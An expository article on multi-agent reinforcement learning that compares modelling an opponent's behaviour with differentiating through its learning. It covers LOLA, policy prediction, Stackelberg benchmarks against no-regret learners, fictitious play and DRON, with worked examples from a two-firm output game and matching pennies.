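# Modelling an Opponent's Behaviour versus Differentiating Through Its Learning

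## Learning against an opponent that is also learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. Each program, or agent, acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Examples include two pricing programs in one market and two copies of a game-playing program that train against each other.

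An agent whose opponent is also learning can observe the other's behaviour, fit a model to its observations and respond to the model. Alternatively, it can work out how its own behaviour will change what the other learns next, and act accordingly. Researchers usually call the other agent the "opponent", a term that Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace to early work on competitive games such as chess. The word no longer implies hostility, and Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, use it for any other agent, cooperative or adversarial.

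### Policies, returns and gradient steps

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the policy parameters are the numbers that define it. In a very small game they may be little more than the probabilities themselves; in a neural network they are the connection weights. Different parameters can give the same behaviour. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that reordering the weights inside a network's layers can leave its behaviour unchanged, so nobody can recover the exact weights by watching the actions.

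An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over a stretch of play, where a reward t rounds from now is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, treat the discount factor as a way to model a game that has a small chance of ending after each round. Under this interpretation, the value of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues chose for the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to a game that lasts 25 rounds on average.

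Most agents in this literature learn by gradient ascent. The agent estimates, for each parameter, how fast its return would change if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction of steepest increase in return, plays again and repeats the process. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent is one learning rule, a procedure for turning an agent's experience into a new policy.

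### Why the target moves

In a game, an agent's return depends on the opponent's policy as well as its own. If the opponent's policy never changes, the opponent is effectively part of the environment, and methods built for a single learner work as intended. But when the opponent updates its policy, the same action in the same situation can later earn a different reward. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call such an environment non-stationary and note that the mathematical guarantees of single-agent methods no longer hold in it.

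A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other agents as fixed. This is attractive because the agent needs no model of the opponent, existing single-agent software runs unchanged, and the opponent changes little over one small step. Naive learners are still the usual baseline. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), they are two language models that play repeated games. Each model's prompt contains the rules and the latest pair of moves, and both models update their parameters at the end of every episode.

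The small errors can add up, though. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one number per player. One player sets x and wants the product xy to be low; the other sets y and wants it high. At x = 0, y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone. If they start at x = 1, y = 0 and both take gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to (1, 0.1) and the second to (0.99, 0.2). They continue to spiral outwards around (0, 0), and after a hundred steps they are about 1.6 times as far from it as when they began. This happens because each player computes its step for the other's current position, which is out of date once both have moved. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but never turns it inwards.

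### Two ways to take the opponent into account

Albrecht and Stone define an opponent model as a function that takes part of the observed history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its goals. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the model uses past interactions to predict action probabilities and the agent derives its own policy from them. How well this works against an opponent that is learning depends on the model. Early methods avoided tracking changes by assuming fixed behaviour, so their models describe the opponent as it was when it made the recorded moves. Refitting the model on recent moves reduces this lag. A response model reduces it further because it also predicts how the opponent's behaviour changes when the agent changes its own.

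An agent that differentiates through its opponent's update uses the opponent's learning rule to compute the step the opponent is about to take. That step depends on the agent's own parameters, since the opponent learns by playing against them. The agent can therefore calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the step, and how that would affect its own return. It adds this term to the ordinary gradient of its return and updates its parameters along the sum. Foerster and colleagues built LOLA on this calculation. LOLA is one of several learning-aware methods, which account for the effect of an agent's policy on the opponent's later updates. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) distinguishes methods that assume a particular learning rule, as LOLA does, from methods that treat the opponent's learning as a larger game, or "meta-game".

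### Anticipating, shaping and exploiting

Suppose Ana drives her neighbour Ben to work. They agreed on eight o'clock, but each time Ana waits for him, Ben comes out a minute later the next morning. When she leaves without him, he comes out several minutes earlier the next morning. Today he came out at 8:07.

If Ana plans to be at the car at 8:07 tomorrow, she is responding to a model of her passenger's past behaviour. If she plans for 8:08, she is anticipating his next adjustment, which she predicts and responds to but takes as given. If she drives off at eight sharp, she is shaping his behaviour, because she gives up his company and his share of the petrol money that morning in order to change his timekeeping.

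Ana exploits Ben when she gains at his expense. Shaping his learning so that he gets to the car by eight may suit both of them if they then avoid the traffic. But she could also shape it so that he stands in the cold at ten to eight while she finishes her coffee, and then she exploits him through the way he learns. She could exploit him without shaping, too. If Ben never looks at the receipt and pays half of whatever sum she names, she needs only an accurate model of his behaviour.

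In *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, Zhang and Lesser (2010) had gradient learners anticipate by responding to the policy they expected the opponent to have next. LOLA later added shaping. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) writes anticipation and shaping as separate terms of one gradient, so an agent can use either without the other.

### What an agent can see of its opponent

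All of these calculations need some knowledge of the opponent, and it comes at five levels of access.

- **Actions.** The agent sees what the opponent does. Even this can fail: in simulated robot soccer, Albrecht and Stone note, a player has to infer the others' actions from changes on the field.
- **Payoffs.** The agent knows what outcomes are worth to the opponent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues separate an agent that sees the opponent's rewards as they arrive from one that has the whole reward function at the start.
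- **Policy.** The agent can look up how the opponent would act in any situation, including situations that play has never reached.
- **Parameters.** The agent can read the numbers behind the policy.
- **Learning rule.** The agent knows how the opponent updates. The rule includes a learning rate, and an agent that does not know the rate has to assume one. This assumed value is the look-ahead rate. Hutter leaves it to whoever deploys the agent, and it need not match the truth.

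The levels are not strictly ordered. Someone who has an opponent's weights and network design can run its policy but may not know its objective. To predict a naive learner's next learning step exactly, an agent needs the learner's payoffs, parameters and learning rule.

How much of this is realistic depends on the setting.

| Access | Self-play in a simulator | Rival firms | Open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|
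| Actions | Yes | Often, such as posted prices | Yes, where they interact |
| Payoffs | Yes | Rough estimates | Only if the owner discloses the goal |
| Policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parameters | Yes | No | Yes, if the weights are public |
| Learning rule | Yes | A guess | Yes, if the training code is public |

In self-play, a match between two agents that use the same method, one researcher usually controls both agents and has full access to them. But Foerster and colleagues concede that in adversarial settings the opponent's parameters are typically hidden. Open-source agents come closest to what Hutter calls mutual transparency, where each side can predict how the other will play against it. He builds on earlier work in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. If each agent waits to predict the other before acting, neither ever finishes, so Hutter requires each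 agent to ignore its prediction at least some small fraction of the time. Published weights also become outdated if the agent keeps learning after release.

Methods are hard to compare fairly when they receive different information, because a high score is more impressive from an agent that was given less. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, list what each entrant in their tournaments receives. Their own method gets its own payoffs and the moves of each match. A version of LOLA gets the observed actions and both players' payoffs, and assumes that the opponent is a naive learner. Other entrants get the opponent's policy, and one of these also gets 2,048 unscored practice matches against the opponent before every update.

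### The test games

Most of the experiments use a handful of small games. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with the agent's own first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 / −1 | −3 / 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 0 / −3 | −2 / −2 |

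Defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Both players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing just its own policy. Payoffs vary between papers, so raw scores are not directly comparable. Lee and colleagues, for example, give each player 3 points for mutual cooperation.

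In the iterated prisoner's dilemma the same two players meet round after round and can react to what has happened. A memory-one policy reacts only to the previous round, and five numbers describe it completely: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Two examples, with the agent's own last move written first:

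| | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The form is popular because one can calculate the exact return of any two such policies, and hence exact gradients, without playing any rounds. It also helps to separate reacting from learning, which changes the policy's five numbers. A tit-for-tat player may change its move every round, but its five numbers stay fixed, so Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as a stationary strategy.

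Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move, which changes the opponent's incentives. With γ at 0.96, an opponent that always cooperates against it gets a return of −25. One that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, for a return of −48. Alternating between defection and cooperation gives about −37. For these payoffs, cooperation gives a higher return than both alternatives whenever γ is above one half, so a selfish opponent that looks far enough ahead will cooperate.

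Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, also praise tit-for-tat for being easy to explain, limiting losses to defectors, and allowing a return to cooperation after an accidental defection. That return depends on the partner. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident once, they alternate defections indefinitely and average −1.5 a round.

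This also explains why the sources seem to disagree. Foerster and colleagues count a pair of tit-for-tat players as a Nash equilibrium of the iterated game. Lerer and Peysakhovich disagree, arguing that the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. Without slips, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same against a tit-for-tat player, so neither player gains by switching and the pair is an equilibrium. If slips can happen, unconditional cooperation is the better reply because it ends the exchange of defections.

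In matching pennies, the players cannot both gain by cooperating. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds, since an opponent can exploit any bias towards heads or tails. In the iterated version, a memory-one policy again consists of five probabilities, here of playing heads.

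Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced the Coin Game as a richer variant of the prisoner's dilemma. A red and a blue player move around a grid that holds one coin at a time, with a random position and colour. A player takes a coin by stepping onto it and scores 1 point whatever its colour, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can, each has an expected score of zero, because it gains 1 point for each coin it takes and loses 2 points for, on average, half the coins its opponent takes. If both leave the other's coins alone, each scores 1 point for every coin of its own colour, with no losses.

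No single move in this game counts as cooperating or defecting, so an agent has to judge a whole path across the board. It also has to remember who took which coins to respond in kind. Foerster and colleagues therefore use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. With these networks, the agents can't calculate returns and gradients exactly, as they could with memory-one policies, and have to estimate them from samples of play.

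## The two routes worked through in a two-firm game

Two firms sell the same product. In each period the first firm produces x units and the second produces y, and the market price is 12 − x − y. Production is free, so each firm's profit is its output times the price, which is x(12 − x − y) for the first and y(12 − x − y) for the second. Each firm's policy is a single number, its output, so the methods are easy to compare by hand. The figures in this example are calculated from the two profit formulas and don't come from a published study.

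### Modelling the rival's output

The second firm is a naive learner. As it raises its output y, its profit changes at the rate 12 − x − 2y. With a learning rate of δ, it moves its output from y to y + δ(12 − x − 2y) each period. Its output stops changing at y = 6 − x/2, which is its best reply to x.

The first firm fits a model to the rival's recent outputs, predicts that the rival will produce the same amount, y, again, and chooses its best reply, 6 − y/2. The firms settle at the Nash equilibrium of 4 units each, where the price is 4 and each earns 16.

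By then the model's predictions are perfect, since the rival produces 4 units every period. But the model leaves out how the rival would react to a different x, and the first firm could earn 18 by accounting for that reaction.

### Anticipating the rival's next step

Suppose the first firm knows the rival's profit formula and learning rule. It can forecast the rival's next output as y + h(12 − x − 2y), where h is the look-ahead rate, and follow the gradient of its own profit at that forecast instead of at the rival's current output. Zhang and Lesser call this policy prediction.

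The forecast doesn't change where the firms end up, and both still earn 16. When each produces 4, the rival's gradient is zero, so the forecast equals the rival's current output and the first firm has no reason to change its own.

Anticipation can still make a large difference to the path towards equilibrium. In the game over the product xy, two naive learners spiral away from the equilibrium, but they spiral towards it if both anticipate. With a learning rate and a look-ahead rate of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.6 times its initial value after a hundred steps.

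Zhang and Lesser prove a general version of this for games with two players and two actions each. Under plain gradient ascent, only the players' average payoffs are guaranteed to approach those of a Nash equilibrium. With policy prediction, the strategies themselves converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if only one player predicts and the other uses plain gradient ascent. The look-ahead has to be short, because players who predict too far ahead can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

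The proof assumes that a player knows its own payoffs, the other player's current strategy, and either the other player's gradient or the other player's payoffs. *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* also contains a practical version of the algorithm that needs only the player's own rewards. The proof does not cover this version, but it converged faster than three earlier algorithms in experiments on small games, task allocation, and network routing.

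### The three-part gradient

The forecast y + h(12 − x − 2y) itself contains x. If the first firm produces one more unit, the rival's next output is lower by h. An anticipating firm ignores this effect. A learning-aware firm counts it, so it maximises

x(12 − x − [y + h(12 − x − 2y)])

with respect to every x in the expression. The derivative has three parts. With V₁ and V₂ for the two firms' profits, they are:

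| Part | General form | In this game |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | ∂V₁/∂x | 12 − 2x − y |
| Anticipating term | h · ∂V₂/∂y · ∂²V₁/∂x∂y | −h(12 − x − 2y) |
| Shaping term | h · ∂V₁/∂y · ∂²V₂/∂x∂y | hx |

For two-player games in general, Hutter's version of this split holds only up to terms in h². It is exact in this game because the first firm's profit is linear in y.

The shaping term is the product of h, the effect of y on the first firm's profit, and the effect of x on the rival's gradient. Each extra unit the rival produces lowers the price by 1 and so lowers the first firm's profit by x. Each extra unit the first firm produces lowers the rival's gradient by 1. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive and the term pushes the first firm to produce more.

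In LOLA, Foerster and colleagues drop the anticipating term and keep the other two, which gives 12 − 2x − y + hx. Dropping it doesn't change the resting point against a naive learner, because once the rival has stopped moving the anticipating term is zero, though the shaping term is not. Letcher and colleagues prove that anticipating alone preserves the points where naive learners would rest, and that the shaping term in general moves them.

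Substituting the rival's best reply, y = 6 − x/2, into the gradient gives 6 − 1.5x + hx, which is zero at the new resting point, x = 6/(1.5 − h).

| Look-ahead rate h | Outputs (firm / rival) | Profits (firm / rival) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 4 | 16 / 16 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 / 3.6 | 17.28 / 12.96 |
| 0.5 | 6 / 3 | 18 / 9 |
| 0.75 | 8 / 2 | 16 / 4 |
| 1 | 12 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The firm's highest possible profit is 18, at h = 0.5. This is the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm, the leader, commits to an output and the other, the follower, chooses its best reply. The firm exploits its rival, whose profit falls from 16 to 9.

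A naive learner with a learning rate of 0.5 jumps to its best reply in one step, so a one-step forecast covers the rival's whole adjustment. With h = 1, the firm expects the rival to cut output twice as far as it really will, and raises its own output until the price is zero.

So the best look-ahead rate is not the rival's true learning rate. If the rival learns at 0.1 and the firm correctly sets h to 0.1, the firm produces about 4.29 and earns only 16.53, because one step covers just a fifth of the rival's eventual adjustment. Hutter notes that using a look-ahead rate well above the opponent's real rate amounts to looking several steps ahead.

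### Fitting the rival's response

The firm can also reach an output of 6 and a profit of 18 without differentiating through anything. Suppose it produces 4 until the rival settles at 4, then produces 5 until the rival settles at 3.5. The straight line through these two observations is y = 6 − x/2. Substituting this response model into the firm's profit formula gives x(6 − x/2), which is highest at x = 6.

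The only information the firm needs to do this is the rival's outputs and its own payoffs, but it also has to vary its own output. If the firm has always produced 4, it has only seen the rival produce 4, and a model in which the rival never reacts fits those data as well as one in which the rival does.

The firm also has to wait for the rival to adjust. A rival with a learning rate of 0.1 closes a fifth of the remaining gap to its best response each period, so after the firm raises its output from 4 to 5, the rival produces 3.9 after one period and about 3.55 after ten. If the firm measures the response after one period, it finds a slope of −0.1 instead of −0.5. If it keeps acting on that slope, it ends up at an output of 4.29, the same as a shaping firm with h = 0.1. The experiment also looks like a mistake at first, because the firm's profit drops from 16 to 15 when it raises its output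 and reaches 17.5 only once the rival has adjusted.

The gradient method avoids the experiment and the wait, but it requires the rival's payoffs and learning rule. The better method therefore depends on what the firm can see. Later methods such as LeMOL and LILI use neural networks to learn how an opponent changes.

### When both firms shape

If both firms follow the LOLA gradient with h = 0.5, each settles at an output of 4.8 units, where 12 − 2.5x = 0. The price is 2.4 and each firm earns 11.52. Each has raised its output to make the other cut back, wrongly assuming that the other is a naive follower.

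An owner choosing a method for its firm therefore faces these profits, with its own first:

| | Rival models | Rival shapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm models** | 16 / 16 | 9 / 18 |
| **Firm shapes** | 18 / 9 | 11.52 / 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Shaping earns more whatever the rival does, yet two shaping firms earn less than two modelling firms.

Hutter found the same structure in Letcher and colleagues' tandem game, in which two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways. Each likes to pedal forwards, but both suffer when their efforts don't cancel out. Two LOLA riders each push harder, expecting the other to yield, and both end up worse off than naive learners would. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Their method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), weakens the shaping term where it would interfere with convergence. In Hutter's simulations, two SOS riders did better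 than two LOLA riders, but a LOLA rider exploited an SOS rider, so each owner would still pick LOLA.

When both firms shape, the result depends on the anticipating term, which LOLA omits. If both keep it, with h still at 0.5, each produces 6 units, the price is zero and neither earns anything. With all three parts included, each firm forecasts the other's output as 6 − x/2 regardless of what the other is producing now, so both act as leader. An owner facing such a rival would do better to act as follower and earn 9.

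A firm with a response model does better against a shaping rival than a second shaping firm would, because it measures the rival's reaction instead of assuming one. A LOLA firm with h = 0.5 settles at an output of y = 8 − 2x/3 when the other firm holds its output at x. A firm that estimates this line from the rival's behaviour produces 6 and earns 12, while the LOLA firm produces 4 and earns 8. This works only as long as the rival keeps the same learning rule.

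### Why the firms don't learn to cooperate

The firms' combined profit is highest when they produce 6 units in total. If each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. Neither route leads to this outcome, because each firm's own gradient at that point is 3, which pushes its output up, and the shaping term hx pushes it up further. If one firm holds back, a naive rival produces more.

Restraint would be profitable for a firm only if its rival responded to it. If the rival always copied the firm's last output, a firm that kept producing x would earn x(12 − 2x) in the long run. This is highest at x = 3, so a selfish firm would choose the cooperative output. But a policy that consists of one fixed output cannot express such a rule. Memory-one policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can, and Foerster and colleagues report that pairs of LOLA agents learn to reciprocate in that game.

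A single parameter can be enough if it describes how one player reacts to the other's move. In the ultimatum game that Hutter studies, a proposer splits $10 either evenly or 8–2 in its own favour. The responder accepts every fair split, and its one parameter sets how likely it is to accept an unfair one. If it refuses, neither player gets anything. A naive responder always learns to accept unfair splits more often, because $2 is better than nothing. From some starting points, a LOLA responder with a look-ahead rate of 1 learns to refuse them more often, which gives the proposer a reason to be fair.

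### The Stackelberg value as a benchmark

A separate line of theory concerns how much an agent can gain from a learning opponent in general. The agent, called the optimiser, and the opponent, called the learner, play a game with finitely many actions for T rounds. The learner is usually assumed to be no-regret, which is a weaker assumption than a specific update formula. Its regret is the total payoff of its best single action in hindsight, minus what it actually earned. No-regret means that this regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

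The benchmark is the Stackelberg value V, the most the optimiser can earn per round by committing to one fixed mix of actions if the learner always plays its best reply. In the two-firm game, V is 18. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no action has an alternative that is always at least as good.

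At the exact Stackelberg mix, the learner may be indifferent between the reply the optimiser wants and another one. In the proof, the optimiser therefore gives up a little payoff by shifting its mix slightly, until the wanted reply is strictly best. Every other reply then adds a fixed amount to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose other replies in only a vanishing share of rounds. The optimiser needs to know the learner's payoffs to find the right mix, but not its learning rule.

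In three cases V is also the upper limit, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. The first is when the game is constant-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The second is when the learner has only two actions. The third is when the learner has no swap regret, meaning that for each of its actions, it could not have done much better by playing some other action in all the rounds where it chose that one.

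Outside these cases an optimiser can sometimes do better than V. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose past total is far behind the best. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gives more probability to actions with higher past totals. The following game, constructed here for illustration, has the optimiser's payoff first:

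| | Learner plays L | Learner plays M | Learner plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimiser plays Up** | 0 / 0.1 | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| **Optimiser plays Down** | 0 / −1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The optimiser gains only when it plays Down against M. Against a fixed mix, the learner prefers M to R only if the optimiser plays Up at least half the time. The optimiser's losses from Up against M then cancel its gains, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

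Now suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The optimiser plays Up for the first 500 rounds. The learner plays L, whose total rises to 50, while the total for R falls to −500. The optimiser then plays Down for the rest of the game. After 50 rounds of Down, L has lost its lead and the learner switches to M. The learner stays on M because R's total rises by only 1 in each Down round, so R needs all 500 to make up its deficit. The optimiser scores 1 in each of the last 450 rounds, which gives it an average of 0.45 per round over the whole game, whereas no fixed mix could earn more than 0.

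The learner met its no-regret guarantee, because it earned 0 in total and no single action would have earned more. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) argues more generally that a no-regret guarantee protects the learner relative to its own benchmark but does not place a comparable limit on the optimiser's payoff. A learner with no swap regret would have avoided this outcome, because swap regret counts the gain from replacing M with R, and R was better in all 450 of those rounds.

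Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, calculate the most that an optimiser can earn against any no-regret learner and construct a learner against which it can earn that much. In some games the optimiser can earn less against ordinary mean-based learners, because they avoid actions that are worse than an alternative whatever the optimiser does.

The optimiser is guaranteed V only when it faces a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners where the optimiser earns less than its Stackelberg value. The optimiser can still secure a version of that value in which the learners' replies may be correlated with each other.

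### The cost of planning the best sequence

The optimiser can find its Stackelberg mix quickly by solving a few small linear programs. Finding the best sequence of moves is much harder. For mean-based learners, Deng and colleagues describe it as a control problem in which the state is the learner's past totals for each action, and each of the optimiser's moves shifts those totals. They left open how to solve it efficiently.

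*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that there are games in which every polynomial-time method falls short of the optimiser's best sequence of moves by at least a fixed amount per round, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is true even when the optimiser knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact update rule. The result extends one for multiplicative weights in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) to a wide class of mean-based learners, and it also holds if the optimiser may randomise in every round.

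These are worst-case results, and small games can be easy. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* mentions an efficient method against multiplicative weights when each player has two actions. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games, an optimiser that replies optimally to the learner's current mixed strategy in every round comes within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total. The difficulty arises in the games where planning ahead could help the optimiser most.

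### What the optimiser has to know

Real firms seldom know their rivals' payoffs. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show that an optimiser cannot in general discover these payoffs through play and still earn its Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner has no regret. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the optimiser might use, there is a no-regret learner that keeps it a fixed amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of the games. The optimiser could steer the learner in either game if it knew which one it was playing, so the obstacle is identifying the game.

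The optimiser can overcome this obstacle if it knows something about the learning rule, because it can then infer the learner's payoffs from the learner's updates. Zhang and colleagues work through two cases. In the first, the learner has two actions, and each of its steps improves its payoff against the optimiser's last move. The direction of a step shows which action is currently better for the learner, so the optimiser can search for the mix of its own actions at which the direction changes. In the second, the learner follows a gradient-like rule with known step sizes, and the optimiser can work back from each noisy step to the payoffs that caused it. In both cases, the optimiser explores first, then commits to a mix slightly on the safe side of its estimate.

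In a simple version of the second case, the rival's output falls from 4 to 3.9 in the first period after x rises to 5. If the firm knows that the learning rate is 0.1, it can infer from this change that the rival's gradient was −1. If it also knows that the gradient is a linear function of the two outputs, it can recover the rival's whole response from three suitable observations, without waiting for the rival's output to settle.

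Brown and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for unknown payoffs. They show that the optimiser can learn an approximately optimal commitment from any learner whose regret stays low at every point in the game, provided that each of the learner's possible best replies is optimal over more than a tiny range of the optimiser's mixed strategies. The conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result seems to arise because their learner only has to keep its regret low over the game as a whole, so it can mislead the optimiser early on.

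Even so, learning the commitment can take exponentially many rounds. The optimiser has to repeat a mix until the learner plays its best reply, and a mean-based learner weighs its whole history, so each new test may have to outweigh all the earlier ones. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the rounds needed grow exponentially with the number of actions the optimiser has. A polynomial number is enough against learners that adapt quickly to recent play, including those that use online gradient descent, the same kind of rule the naive rival uses.

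## Fitting a model to observed play: fictitious play and DRON

Fictitious play is one of the earliest methods for responding to a model of an opponent. The mathematician George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a computer algorithm for solving zero-sum games and published it in 1951. A player that uses it follows four steps:

1. In the first round, choose any action.
2. After each round, add one to the count for the action the opponent has just played.
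3. Divide the counts by the number of rounds so far, and treat the results as the probabilities of the opponent's next action.
4. Work out the expected payoff of each available action against those probabilities, play the best one and return to step 2.

In fictitious play, a player needs only its own payoffs and the opponent's past actions, not the opponent's payoffs, policy or learning rule. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, points out that counting past actions assumes the opponent draws every action from the same fixed probabilities. This assumption is false when both players use fictitious play, because each changes its action as its counts change.

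### A run of matching pennies

In matching pennies, one player, the matcher, wins when the coins match. Suppose both players use fictitious play and choose heads in the first round and whenever their counts are tied.

| Rounds | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner | Matcher's heads / tails so far | Mismatcher's heads / tails so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Matcher | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
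| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 3 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| 4–6 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 |
| 7–10 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher | 3 / 7 | 5 / 5 |
| 11–15 | Heads | Heads | Matcher | 8 / 7 | 10 / 5 |
| 16–21 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 14 / 7 | 10 / 11 |

In round 4, for example, the matcher has counted one head and two tails, so it switches to tails. The mismatcher has counted three heads and no tails, so it stays on tails and loses.

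Each winning streak is one round longer than the one before, but the total number of rounds grows faster, so each new streak moves the overall frequencies less. The matcher's share of heads is 30% after 10 rounds, 67% after 21, 39% after 36 and 60% after 55. Both players' frequencies approach one half, which is the equilibrium. However, the players never behave randomly, and late in the game each one nearly always repeats its last move.

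### Where fictitious play converges and where it cycles

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play solves every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Her proof tracks the highest average payoff the first player could have earned by always playing one action against the second player's record, and the lowest average the second player could have held the first player to by always playing one action against the first player's record. The value of the game, the average payoff the first player can guarantee, always lies between these two averages.

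Robinson proves by induction on the size of the game that the two averages converge to the same value. If every action is a best reply at some point in a long stretch of play, the actions' running totals cannot be far apart, which limits the gap between the averages. If some action is never a best reply during that stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, for which the result holds by the induction hypothesis.

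The proof covers both simultaneous and alternating play, and Robinson observed that alternating play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples. Berger writes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's process also differs from the modern one in the order in which players update their beliefs.

Convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, as it does in the run of matching pennies. The first counterexample without ties between best replies appeared only in 2025. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends it to a family of games, one for every whole number k from 2 upwards. Each player has (k + 1)² − 5 actions, and the error shrinks only as t^(−1/k). The error here is how much the two players together could gain by best-responding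 to each other's record. At the 1/√t rate, halving it takes four times as many rounds. It takes eight times as many in the 11-action game and 256 times as many in the 76-action game.

Outside zero-sum games the frequencies may never settle at all. In 1964 Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave an example with three actions per player. The payoffs below follow the ordering in his example, with the row player's first:

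| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| **Action 2** | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| **Action 3** | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and earn 1 per round on average. Suppose both start with action 1, and a player whose best replies are tied repeats its last action. They then play (1, 1) for 1 round, (1, 3) for 3 rounds, (3, 3) for 9, (3, 2) for 24 and (2, 2) for 63. The column player chooses action 2 in 87 of these 100 rounds.

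Each later stretch is about two and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, and the frequencies keep swinging around the equilibrium without getting closer to it. Even so, both players earn more than they would in equilibrium. They never land on a 0 / 0 cell, and they average 1.73 and 1.27 over the 100 rounds.

### DRON: a neural network in place of the counts

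Counting actions is enough in matching pennies because every round presents the same choice. In a game such as football, the opponent's best move depends on where the players and the ball are, and few situations recur often enough for counting to work. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) uses neural networks instead. Its Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON) builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method for a single learner.

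A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. After receiving reward r and reaching new situation s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards r plus γ times the highest Q-value in s′. In a DQN, a neural network calculates these values from a description of the situation.

If the opponent varies, a plain DQN learns one compromise value for each action across all the opponents it has met. DRON therefore has a further network whose inputs are statistics about the current opponent's past behaviour. He and colleagues tried two ways to use its output:

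- **Concatenation.** The agent joins the output to its internal description of the situation and calculates the Q-values from both.
- **Mixture of experts.** Several expert networks each calculate a full set of Q-values from the situation alone. The opponent network produces a weight for each expert, and the weights sum to 1. The final value is Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + w_K Q_K(s, a).

The mixture follows the formula for an action's value against an uncertain opponent, which averages the action's values against each possible behaviour, weighted by how likely each behaviour is. Training does not specify which types of opponent exist. The experts specialise because doing so improves the predicted returns. DRON's main output is the values of the agent's own actions against this opponent. It predicts the opponent's actions only if its designer adds that prediction as an extra training task.

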